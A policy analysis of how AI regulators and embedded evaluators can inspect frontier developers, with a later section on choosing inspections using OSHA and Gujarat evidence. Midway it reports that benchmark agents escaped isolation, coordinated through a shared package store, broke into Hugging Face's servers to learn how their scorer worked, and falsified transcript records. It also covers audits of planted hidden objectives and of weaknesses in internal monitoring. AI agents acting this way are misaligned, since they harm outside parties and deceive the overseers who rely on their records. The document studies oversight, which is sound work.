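The ICO seems to have obtained these commitments mainly through dialogue. Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit* describes a programme of commitments and monitoring based on existing law. It's unclear whether the ICO sent any of the ten developers a formal notice. Even if it didn't, its powers gave them a reason to cooperate, because a company that refused to talk could expect a compulsory demand.

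The ICO opened a formal investigation into the Grok system of the eleventh developer, xAI, and paused its supervisory talks with the company. The investigation, which is still open, concerns possible breaches of data rights that could fuel harmful sexualised material. Outsiders can notice a fault of this kind more easily than a poor internal assessment, since people can recognise a sexualised picture of themselves.

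The company under the most suspicion left the programme, and the others could see what had happened to it, so the programme does not show that persuasion works on ten companies out of 11. It is also unclear from the phrase "made or promised" how much has changed so far. The ICO says it is monitoring progress, which matters because promised reforms do not always last, as the American car-safety regulator's record suggests.

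### Access by agreement

The UK's AI Security Institute depends on developers' consent, yet The Decoder reports that in May 2026 it was the only government body in Europe to have tested Mythos directly, while the European Commission was still holding meetings.

The institute's skill and the trust it had built are likely reasons. A developer may want the results of a good test, and inviting testers who cannot fine it is less risky. But one case is not enough to distinguish these reasons from others. Anthropic might have preferred an institute it already knew, or thought that a single technical body would keep the model safer than several EU departments.

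When access is voluntary, the company can decide which model the testers see, when they see it, how long they have and whether they can switch off the safeguards. It can also refuse access next time, so the testers have a reason to be careful about publishing embarrassing results. If they find a serious fault, they cannot order the company to fix it or delay the release.

Bodies with less power can share what they know with more powerful ones. The ICO has asked the institute, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, about recent tests and deployments of AI agents. Such sharing could give a regulator technical knowledge it lacks, but it could also make developers more cautious about what they show the institute.

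### Too few people to check the answers

In June Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Dagens PS reported in August that the office had about 145 staff and that, by one researcher's estimate, about 35 worked on the most powerful models. It added that the work would probably require more than 150 people, but that recruitment was slow because the EU could not match AI companies' salaries.

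The estimate of 150 staff is rough, but a comparison with banking suggests it's reasonable. If about ten companies need close attention, a staff of 35 to 40 provides roughly four people per company. A staff of 150 would provide 15, close to the number the Federal Reserve assigned to each of the largest US banks in 2014.

A small team can demand information, but it needs far more time to check whether the answers are true. In the open letter that Uuk describes, civil-society groups and researchers argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Virkkunen herself said that advanced models are becoming harder to evaluate, and that evaluating them takes great expertise and enough time.

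The scientific panel can supply some of that expertise. According to the European Commission, its members serve renewable 24-month terms and mostly work in academia. They can suggest good questions, as they did for the incident requests, but they cannot follow a developer from week to week because they have other jobs.

The shortage of staff also means that pursuing every incident in the news takes time away from other risks. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, warned in August against using all of the Commission's enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control. With about four people per company, officials who spend the winter reading answers about escaped agents will have little time to ask whether the same models could manipulate users or help someone build a biological weapon.

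## What access to models, staff and records reveals

The EU's AI Office has too few staff to read everything it can demand, so its officials need to know which records to look at for each question.

| What officials can examine | What they can find out | What they could still miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data and environments | What the developer taught the model and rewarded it for | How the finished model behaves |
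| Intermediate versions of a model | When a dangerous ability appeared, and whether later training removed it | Abilities that nobody tested for |
| Evaluation transcripts | What the model did at each step of a test | How it acts outside tests |
| Monitoring logs | What internal agents did, and whether staff responded to alerts | Activity that the monitors do not cover |
| Incident reports | Which failures the company knows about | Failures it has not noticed |
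| Release decisions | What managers knew when they approved a model | Objections that nobody wrote down |
| Staff | How people apply the written rules in practice | What staff do not know or are afraid to say |

A *training environment* is a simulated task, such as repairing a program, in which the developer rewards the model for success. If a trick earns the same reward as a real repair, the model may learn to cheat. An official who sees only test scores might notice the cheating but not its cause.

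Scores can also mislead. A model may fail a hacking test because it lacks the skill, because it refused the task, or because the test software broke. An official would have to read the transcript to know which.

Companies could supply some of this information in writing. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers disclose how long their internal models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Officials could compare these figures across companies. But a high share of reviewed changes provides little assurance if the reviewers approve everything in seconds. To check for that, an official would need to see the review records and probably talk to a reviewer.

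Staff may say things in person that they would not write down. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests that employees may tell an evaluator who works alongside them about concerns they have not raised with management.

### How much access an auditor needs

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how an auditor's success depends on access to the model, the number of questions the auditor can ask, and computing power. The auditor was a small neural network trained on examples with known answers. At the lowest level of access, it saw only the model's answers. At higher levels, it also saw the model's confidence scores, and then the model's *hidden layers*, the intermediate calculations between question and answer.

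They gave the auditor three tasks:

- **Fairness:** estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people.
- **Manipulation:** tell whether a developer has reported the model's real answer to a question or its answer to a different one.
- **Lies:** tell whether a language model's reply is a lie.

Access made little difference on the fairness task. It reduced the error in the estimated gap by 0.01 to 0.03, while using a larger auditor reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Asking more questions reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditor was large enough to use them. The gap is the difference between two averages of the model's answers, so the answers already contain the information an auditor needs.

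For the other two tasks, the score is the chance that the auditor rates a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.50 and a perfect auditor scores 1.

An auditor that saw only the answers scored about 0.50 on manipulation, no matter how many questions it asked. Access to the confidence score added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. Together these raised the average to only about 0.69, so the auditor needed this access, but it was far from enough.

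This result matters to a regulator that tests a model through the company's API, because the company controls what the API returns. A dishonest company could easily swap one answer for another, but faking several layers of calculations that fit both the question and the answer would be harder.

For lies, the researchers used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. These are the auditor's average scores:

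| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to one hidden layer helped more than 2,900 extra transcripts did. Each further layer usually added 0.01 or less, so a regulator might learn nearly as much from one layer as from all of them. Mistral, one of the four models, was an exception.

With full access and the most data, the auditor scored 0.99 on the kind of lie it had trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds. In some cases extra access or data lowered its score. By Blackwell's theorem, extra information cannot hurt an ideal decision maker, but this auditor had to learn from examples what the hidden layers meant, and it seems to have learned patterns specific to one kind of lie. Regulators will have the same difficulty, because they will have no examples of the kinds of lie that nobody has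 caught yet.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test.

The fairness and manipulation results come from tiny models with five inputs each, so the exact numbers will not carry over to a frontier model. But the access regulators need will probably still depend on the question they are trying to answer. They can start by asking to run more queries if they suspect discrimination, and they need to see inside the model if they suspect the company of faking its answers.

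### Finding a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to investigate it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth, which could only question the model from outside, did not. Goyal and colleagues cite the experiment as a direct comparison of levels of access.

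The result supports giving officials deep access, but one team's failure is weak evidence, because the fourth team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The successful teams had both weights and training data, so their success does not show which an official should ask for first. Researchers who join an auditing exercise also expect to find something, whereas an inspector may be examining a model with nothing wrong with it.

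### Three weeks with the monitoring systems

Evaluators have also examined developers' real internal systems. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. According to METR (2026), one of its employees spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. He found several previously unknown weaknesses. Anthropic has since fixed some of them, and METR judged that none severely undermined the main claims in the company's risk report.

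In October METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the company's internal monitoring, and they also found several previously unknown weaknesses.

A complaint would have been very unlikely to reveal any of these weaknesses, because even the developers' staff had missed them. The two exercises took only three and six person-weeks, which even a small regulator could manage, though it might struggle to hire people with the same skills.

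However, both companies invited the evaluators. A company that wants help finding weaknesses is likely to cooperate, and an unwilling one would be harder to examine.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Evaluators went to OpenAI in the summer of 2026 because its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened.

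In early July, OpenAI ran a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness. The benchmark's designers estimated that this was impossible for 30% to 40% of the targets.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared store of software packages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the program that scored them. On 11 July they began breaking into Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents eventually joined the attack, which wound down over the next two days.

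California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this attack. Nobody was injured, and Goyal and colleagues note that the law counts catastrophic risk only if it comes from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Developers need to provoke bad behaviour to study it, which is a reason to exempt evaluations, but the exemption makes little sense once a test has spread to another company's servers.

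### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits in July and August. They read agents' messages and transcripts, including the models' written reasoning about what to do, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI had reported that its agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark, according to The Decoder. From the agents' reasoning, the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information about how the scorer worked. The agents could already produce the expected answers, but their reasoning contained the mistaken assumption that the scorer would also check how they had got them.

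The right remedy depends on the explanation. Removing the impossible tasks might have eliminated the motive, but hiding the solutions better would not have. Hugging Face could not have made this correction itself, because a victim can see an intruder's actions but not the reasoning behind them.

The investigators also found that in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, an agent had made the record show a different command or result from the real one. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler ones. A regulator would be unwise to rely on a single set of records, even one the company handed over honestly.

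### Checking whether the records were complete

For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That sample could not show how many agents used the message board without joining the attack. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI used a simple search for agents that had used the main message board to find 1,196 transcripts, which it supplied for the third visit. The investigators had already seen some of them.

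To see which transcripts were still missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity.

This check required two sets of records to compare. A regulator could test a company's list of incidents the same way, by drawing a random sample of alerts from the company's monitoring logs and counting how many of the serious ones appear on the list.

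### What the investigators could not find out

There was far too much material for three people to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of *tokens*, the short pieces of text that language models process. The investigators delegated most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. A regulator with demanding questions therefore needs a computing budget as well as legal powers. The investigators' agents also made mistakes that sometimes took a while to catch. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

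The investigators could not query the internal research model behind the other 95% or so of the attackers. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. Disabling a dangerous model is sensible, but it meant the investigators could read what the model had done and could not test whether it would do the same under different instructions.

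They had also agreed with OpenAI to answer only seven questions, which covered:

1. which models took part
2. what instructions the agents had
3. what they did, and in what order
4. how they reasoned
5. whether they hid their actions
6. how they worked together
7. whether the benchmark contributed to their behaviour

The agreement excluded how training had produced this behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned remedies were adequate. A regulator deciding whether to order a fix would most need to know these things.

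### What a legal power would add

An official with an inspection power could insist on pursuing the excluded questions, whereas METR had to accept OpenAI's limits or decline to take part. METR did have some influence over the agenda, since six of the seven questions resembled ones it had previously proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI requested only the seventh.

Legal powers could also make it riskier for a company to withhold information. The investigators could not take data directly from OpenAI's systems and relied on the company's statement that the transcripts were unredacted. A company could be fined for misleading the European Commission, whereas it may lose only some trust by misleading a non-profit.

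Voluntary access was faster, however. OpenAI agreed to the investigation 16 days after the attack ended, and METR published its report on 26 August, four weeks later. The Commission took almost four months to send its questions. A duty to report incidents promptly and preserve the models and logs involved would help officials act sooner.

The OpenAI researchers were also forthcoming, according to METR. Compulsory interviews could produce more complete records, but staff might speak less freely to an official who could fine their employer.

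The strongest argument for a legal power to inspect is that companies can refuse access when it is voluntary. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, apparently the same one that had tested Mythos in May. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed whether agents inside AI companies could escape human control, relied heavily on models and information that participating companies had shared, and a company with something to hide could have declined to take part.

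Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out that voluntary assessments can penalise companies that invite evaluators, because they risk embarrassing findings and lawsuits that other companies avoid by refusing. A legal requirement would expose both groups to the same scrutiny.

### Who decides what evaluators publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman soon made a similar commitment for OpenAI. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence".

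In private negotiations, however, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications as of 5 October, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. A contract that Reuters saw can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. The company's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture. If Anthropic counts Faculty as new, the first report under its public commitment will need Anthropic's approval.

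OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

The report on the Hugging Face attack was an early test of this approach. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a description of the scope and terms of the work. It limited quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, although the investigators' private report contained more than 100. It also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. METR said that, apart from the cuts marked in the report, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

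The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They said this had affected their judgment in drafting, editing and redacting, but they stood by their conclusions. They felt this pressure even though METR accepts no payment for such work.

In September, more than 200 researchers signed a public letter calling for evaluators to have independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The White House accord of the same month does not specify how its outside reviews should work.

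Employees who talk to evaluators may need protection too. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak up. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, such fear reduces what evaluators can learn from staff.

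Governments do not always publish more than companies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that the Trump administration had told the US government's AI testing centre to pause public reports on its model reviews. A pause would affect other regulators as well as the public. American state attorneys general, who have relied on press reports and companies' own accounts, would lose one of their few independent sources.

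### Trade secrets and security

Developers worry that evaluators will pass secrets to competitors. An evaluator who works in a developer's offices may overhear a conversation about the next model, and she will still remember it when she moves to another job.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues reply that other fields manage similar risks. In American patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on secured computers and cannot take copies away. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. AI developers could likewise issue their own laptops to evaluators, limit them to the systems under review, and check their notes before they leave.

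Some precautions would make the assessment worse. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed having employees observe evaluators at work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Under the first, engineers would be less likely to admit problems because a colleague would be listening. Under the second, the few qualified evaluators could each cover fewer companies at a time and would find it harder to compare them.

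Evaluators may need trade secrets as evidence. Details of how OpenAI trained its internal model are valuable to a competitor, but they may also explain why the model's agents attacked another company. No redaction rule can fully protect those details and also let the public judge the explanation.

The security objection is that thieves could steal a model's weights through anyone who has access to them. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which covered only public models, and had later probed its systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

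Security concerns are a stronger argument against remote access than against visits. An evaluator who works on the developer's own computers does not need to send passwords or model weights over the internet. Charnock, Williams and colleagues therefore see stronger security as a benefit of embedded assessments.

Developers also fear that evaluators' findings will damage their reputation or lead to lawsuits. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that companies largely have to accept this risk, because assessments are meant to find out whether something is wrong. But they also mention contracts that would let a developer withdraw before publication. If companies withdrew whenever the findings were bad, the published reports would make the industry look safer than it is.

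For public reports, they recommend that evaluators keep editorial control, that developers have only a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and that evaluators say whether the redactions affect their conclusions. A regulator with an inspection power could also demand the unredacted report and act on it without first settling what the public may read.

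## Choosing what to inspect, and when to follow a complaint

Officials who can read a developer's test records or question its staff can't examine everything, so they need a method for choosing what to inspect, which is called *targeting*. They can choose at random, by risk score, by their own judgement or by following complaints, and many agencies use a mixture.

A lottery gives every company on a list a known chance of inspection. The faults inspectors find are then a fair sample of those that exist, but most visits go to companies with little wrong.

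A risk score ranks companies by how much trouble officials expect to find. It can be as simple as last year's injury rate or the output of software trained on past inspections. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates workplace safety in the US. When it targets by injury rate alone, it visits many firms that fully comply and misses firms that under-report injuries or whose hazards have not yet hurt anyone badly, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*. A score based on past harm would also be low for an AI model with a dangerous ability that nobody has misused.

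Officials who use their own judgement can act on things that no database contains, such as a manager's evasive answers on the last visit. J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* explains that officials with discretion can target the worst offenders, but may also pursue their own goals instead of the policy's.

When an agency follows complaints, people outside it choose what it inspects. They sometimes know exactly where the fault is, but they can only report problems they can see.

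### Faults that never enter the records

A regulator learns whether a company is at fault only if it inspects the company. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, gives the example of hiring, where an employer sees how well a candidate does the job only after hiring them.

Suppose a regulator inspects AI systems only after complaints, and nobody outside the developers can complain about the 60 systems used internally. The regulator's complaints and findings will then all be about released systems, and they will be the same whether 3 or 30 of the 60 internal systems are faulty. No statistical method can distinguish the two cases from these data.

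By inspecting only some systems, the regulator can only work out a range for how many are faulty. If it has inspected 10 systems out of 100 and found 1 faulty, the total is somewhere between 1 and 91. To narrow that range, it has to assume something about the systems it hasn't inspected.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two assumptions that allow a precise estimate. The first is that inspected and uninspected cases with the same recorded features are alike on average. The second is that every kind of case has some chance of being inspected. Choosing cases by complaint violates both assumptions, because complainants act on things they saw that are not in the regulator's records, and outsiders have almost no chance to complain about internal systems.

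The bias can also grow over time. If officials train a risk score on inspections that followed complaints, the score will reflect where people complain, and officials who use it will send inspectors back to the same places. *Beyond Ads* (Henderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes deciding what to inspect as a choice between exploiting what an agency already knows and exploring what it does not. A tax agency can miss new tax shelters if it only exploits, but it wastes its auditors' time if it explores too much.

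If the European Commission has put its questions about containment breaches only to OpenAI and Anthropic, it can't tell whether those two have had more breaches than other developers or just more publicity.

### Random inspections in California

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace-safety regulator randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

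| Effect of a random inspection | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of injuries | 9.4% lower | 2.1% to 17.7% lower |
| Cost of injuries | 26% lower | 8.3% to 51.3% lower |

The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put firms out of business. In testimony to a House of Representatives subcommittee, Levine (2012) estimated very roughly that each inspection saved $230,000 in medical costs and lost earnings over five years.

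He also explained why researchers need random inspections to measure such effects. Inspectors often visit a workplace just after a serious accident, when its injury rate is unusually high. The rate would usually fall back to normal even without a visit, so comparing the rates before and after overstates the inspection's effect.

Inspectors often make firms record more of their injuries, so a safer workplace can look more dangerous. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled after OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records. Levine and his co-authors avoided this problem by counting workers' compensation claims, because inspections give firms no new reason to record those differently. An AI regulator that counts reported incidents could wrongly conclude that the developers it had pushed hardest to keep good logs were the most dangerous.

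The California study is strong evidence, but it is not a true lottery comparison. The Department of Labor rated its causal evidence "moderate" because the researchers didn't have the full list of firms the state had drawn from, so they had to build the comparison group themselves. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the chosen firms they visited.

The study shows that inspections chosen without a tip can make workplaces safer. But it doesn't establish whether this happened because inspectors found hazards that employers had missed or because employers became more careful, and it didn't test inspections that followed complaints.

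### A lottery among the most dangerous workplaces

A larger study, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), used a lottery in which OSHA chose workplaces to inspect from a risk list. The programme ran from 1999 to 2014.

Each year OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries about their injuries. It put the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 or so on a secondary list. Johnson and colleagues report that workplaces on the primary list averaged 12.8 injuries a year per 100 full-time workers, counting only injuries that kept someone off work or on lighter duties. The average for all private workplaces was 2.3.

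Many of OSHA's 81 area offices couldn't inspect every workplace on their lists. Each of these offices entered the number it could manage, and software picked that many at random, so an inspector could visit one workplace and not another that was equally dangerous.

The published estimate is that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. The researchers' preregistered analysis gave a smaller estimate. Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, reports that it showed a 3% fall in serious injuries at workplaces picked by lottery, or 4% at those that inspectors visited. This result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07).

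Part of the gap arises because inspectors later visited many of the workplaces that had lost the lottery. After three years they had visited 78% of the winners and 24% of the losers, so winning raised the chance of a visit by only 54 percentage points. Dividing 3% by 0.54 gives about 6%, which is closer to the published 9%. The published estimate also covers an extra year. The true effect is probably positive but may be smaller than 9%.

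Even by the lower estimate, which comes from the cautious analysis, the inspections appear to have been worth their price. Each one cost OSHA about $3,400 and prevented an estimated 0.8 serious injuries.

### Predicting where an inspection will help

OSHA usually chooses to inspect workplaces with bad records. The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), an article by the same three researchers, gives two reasons why this may be a mistake. A workplace that was dangerous two years ago may have improved since. Inspecting the most dangerous workplace also may not do the most good, because its managers might ignore the inspector.

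Johnson and colleagues therefore used machine learning to make two other lists. One ranked workplaces by how many injuries they were likely to have in future, and the other by how many injuries an inspection was likely to prevent. They estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as it did by using the second list, and nearly that many by using the first. Either list would have been worth up to $850 million over the decade they studied.

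Johnson and colleagues also tested whether their results depended on information that OSHA couldn't have had at the time. They trained their models only on workplaces listed from 2001 to 2006 and used them to choose among those listed from 2007 to 2010. The estimated benefits were similar, but they still come from old data, and employers might behave differently once they learned how the new list worked.

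The researchers could calculate all this, including the later risk scores, only because of the lottery. If OSHA had inspected every workplace above some injury rate and none below it, the researchers would have had no similar workplaces to compare, and no reliable way to find out which ones improve after a visit.

OSHA also put some workplaces on its target lists because they had reported very few injuries or had not answered the survey. It wanted to know whether their data were reliable. An AI regulator could do the same with a developer that has never reported an incident.

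### Polluting factories in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that adding random inspections doesn't always help much. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator and 960 industrial plants. They report that in the year before the study, the average plant received about 1.2 inspections, and about four in ten received fewer than the rules required.

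The researchers gave the regulator enough resources to inspect a random half of the plants more often. Each of those plants got one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, which comes to about three visits a year. Officials could not move the extra visits to plants they found more suspicious. The officials who decided on penalties didn't know whether a report came from a plant chosen for extra visits.

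The extra inspections led to more citations but no clear drop in pollution. In a 2014 version of the study, Duflo and colleagues reported that the regulator was more than twice as likely to inspect the treated plants and to cite them for violations. But it was no more likely to find extreme polluters, which emitted at least five times the legal limit, or to impose costly penalties. Compliance rose only slightly, and average pollution did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

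When officials chose which plants to inspect, they concentrated on a few. Half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those that officials expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen this way cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would. This estimate comes from simulations with a model fitted to the experiment, so it depends on the model's assumptions about how plants and officials behave.

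The same study found that the officials' judgement was useful even though the regulator had poor information about pollution, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

The results from Gujarat and California are less contradictory than they seem. California selected workplaces at random only within dangerous industries, so a typical workplace it inspected probably had hazards that managers could fix cheaply. In Gujarat, the regulator mostly reserved its costly penalties for extreme polluters, so an ordinary polluter that received a citation had little reason to buy new equipment. The Gujarat regulator found many violations through random visits that it would otherwise have missed, and learned more about how common violations were, but it used little of that information.

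### Are complaints a good guide to where faults are?

American officials have argued since the 1970s about when a complaint should lead to an inspection. GAO's *How Effective Are OSHA's Complaint Procedures?* (1979) found that almost every complaint did, although most of the alleged hazards broke no standard and many of the workplaces were not in high-risk industries. This left inspectors with a growing backlog and less time for dangerous workplaces. GAO recommended that officials evaluate complaints first and settle the less serious ones without a visit.

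Smith (1986), in *Greasing the Squeaky Wheel*, disagreed. He compared inspections from 1977 to 1979 and found that those prompted by complaints were about as good at uncovering safety violations as those OSHA had targeted itself. Complaints were also spread across industries much as OSHA's own inspections were. Smith's findings and the one he disputed can both be true, because a complainant may be wrong about the particular hazard but the inspector may find others.

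The trade magazine ISHN later reported a similar pattern from another GAO study. Inspectors found serious violations at only half of the sites they visited, both in targeted inspections and in those prompted by employees' complaints. By 2004 OSHA was sorting complaints by how serious the alleged hazard was, according to GAO's *OSHA's Complaint Response Policies* (2004), and officials said this saved inspectors' time. GAO still wanted better information from complainants.

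These comparisons suggest that complaints were about as good a guide as OSHA's own targeting at the time. But Johnson and colleagues' results imply that this targeting was far from the best available. All of the workplaces also had employees who could see the hazards, which made complaints more useful than they would be for a model that only a few engineers use.

### An example with 100 AI systems

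Suppose a regulator oversees 100 AI systems, of which 5 have a serious fault. Developers have released 40 of the systems, including 2 faulty ones, and use the other 60 internally, including 3 faulty ones. Officials can inspect 10 systems a year. An inspection of a faulty system finds the fault 80% of the time. These numbers are invented.

If officials choose at random, 5% of the systems they inspect will be faulty on average. They will find 10 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.4 faults a year, or two every five years.

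Now suppose they have a risk list with a *hit rate* of 20%, meaning one in five systems on the list is faulty. They will find 10 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.6 faults a year, four times as many.

Complaints arise only for released systems. If 30% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones draw a complaint, the regulator will receive complaints about 0.6 faulty systems and 3.8 sound ones on average, so about 14% of the systems complained about will be faulty (0.6 ÷ 4.4). If officials follow up every complaint first, they will use 4.4 inspections to find 0.48 faults. The other 5.6 inspections, used on the risk list, will find another 0.9. The total is about 1.4, which is fewer than they would find by using all ten inspections on the risk list.

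The result reverses if complainants are more careful. If only 2% of sound systems draw a complaint, complaints cover 0.6 faulty systems and 0.76 sound ones, and the hit rate rises to 44%. Following the complaints takes 1.36 inspections and still finds 0.48 faults. The remaining 8.64 inspections find about 1.4, for a total of about 1.9.

| How officials choose 10 inspections | Hit rate | Faults found |
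| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 5% | 0.4 |
| Complaints first, then the list (10% of sound systems draw complaints) | 14%, then 20% | 1.4 |
| Risk list only | 20% | 1.6 |
| Complaints first, then the list (2% of sound systems draw complaints) | 44%, then 20% | 1.9 |

The complaints about faulty systems are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from mistaken complaints, which use up inspections. The example also assumes that the list's hit rate stays at 20%, no matter how far down the list officials go or which systems they have already checked.

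### When to follow a complaint

The general rule is to follow a complaint when its hit rate is higher than that of the next item on the list. Each inspection finds on average (hit rate × chance of detection) faults, so if the chance of detection is the same for both, only the hit rates matter.

The hit rate of complaints depends on three numbers:

hit rate = πs ÷ [πs + (1 − π)f]

Here *π* is the share of released systems that are faulty, *s* is the share of faulty ones that draw complaints, and *f* is the share of sound ones that do. If *h* is the hit rate of the next item on the list, the complaint is the better choice when

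s ÷ f > [h ÷ (1 − h)] × [(1 − π) ÷ π]

With h = 20% and π = 5%, the right-hand side is 0.25 × 19 = 4.75, so a faulty system has to be at least 4.75 times as likely as a sound one to draw a complaint. It was 3 times as likely in the first case above and 15 times as likely in the second.

The rule does not use the number of complaints. If a publicity campaign made people twice as willing to complain about every system, faulty or sound, the hit rate would stay the same. The regulator would hear about more of the faulty systems but would also have to handle twice as many mistaken complaints.

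"The next item" matters because the hit rate on real lists falls as officials work down them. Suppose the first five systems on the list have a hit rate of 30% and the next five only 10%. The average is still 20%, and the list alone still finds 1.6 faults. But complaints with a 14% hit rate are better than the lower half of the list. Officials who inspect the top five, then follow the complaints, then return to the list will find about 1.7. Even fairly poor complaints can therefore deserve an inspection once officials have dealt with the most suspicious systems.

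Officials can improve the list further by using complaints to reorder it. If a system has a 20% chance of a fault, and a complaint is 3 times as likely for a faulty system as for a sound one, a complaint raises that chance to about 43%. The same complaint about an average system raises the chance from 5% to only about 14%. This calculation treats the complaint and the score as independent evidence, so it is less reliable if both come from the same source, such as a news story.

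Faults also differ in how much harm they do and how long they take to check. A fuller rule compares this quantity for each possible inspection:

hit rate × chance of detection × harm prevented ÷ hours of work

A complaint with a 14% hit rate would then be worth checking before a list item with a 20% hit rate if it took less than about two-thirds as long to check, or if the alleged fault were about one and a half times as harmful. A detailed complaint can easily save that much time by naming the document officials should ask for.

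Officials have to know the hit rates to use any version of the rule. They can learn these rates only by recording why they chose each inspection and what they found.

### Choosing within a company

OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the millions of workplaces they oversee, so their main problem is choosing which ones to visit. Only about ten companies train the most advanced AI models. A regulator could examine all of them every year, and it would make little sense to select them at random and risk skipping one of the largest. Random selection is more useful for smaller developers, which are more numerous.

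For the largest developers, officials mostly have to choose what to examine inside each company. They could randomly sample monitoring alerts to check whether staff handled them properly. They could also use a risk score to rank internal agents by their permissions, with those that can change training code near the top. An experienced official might ask about a safety test the company dropped shortly before a release. A tip from an employee could lead officials to one file among millions.

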